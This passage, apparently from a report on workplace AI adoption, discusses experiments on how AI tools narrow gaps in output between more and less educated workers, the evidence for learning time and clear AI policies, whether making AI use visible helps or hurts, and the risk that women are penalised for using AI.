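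Giving everyone the same tool can narrow differences in what people produce. In the Argentine experiment, AI closed about three-quarters of the gap between more and less educated people. When Cruces and colleagues then gave participants another task without AI, education still affected how well they did. Chat records also showed that the more educated group used the AI somewhat more effectively. An employer that supplies AI to everyone may therefore get more equal work from its staff without making them equally able to work without it or equally ready for a harder job.

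There is less evidence about protected learning time and explicit permission. The law firm manager who gave paralegals time to practise also arranged training and mentoring, so the effect of the time alone is unclear. The link Gallup found between clear AI policies and higher use may reflect other differences between employers. A firm could test either measure by introducing it in a randomly chosen half of its teams, for example by giving them two hours a week to learn AI, and then comparing assignments, ratings and promotions across all teams over the next two years.

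Making AI use visible might help colleagues stay in touch. In the experiment by Chow's team, participants' wish for help was about 0.31 points higher after they used AI in a workspace their colleagues could see than after they used it privately. Some explained that colleagues would already know the context and could see that they had tried. But in the Upwork experiment, workers used AI less when an evaluator could see how often they used it. A shared workspace may therefore work better if managers do not use it to judge people.

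A course that triples women's use of AI could harm some of the women it is meant to help if colleagues mark women down more than men for using it. To prevent this, the employer would also have to change how managers judge the work, for example by not telling them whether AI was used. Explicitly encouraging AI use may also reduce the penalty, but researchers have not tested whether it reduces the extra penalty for women.
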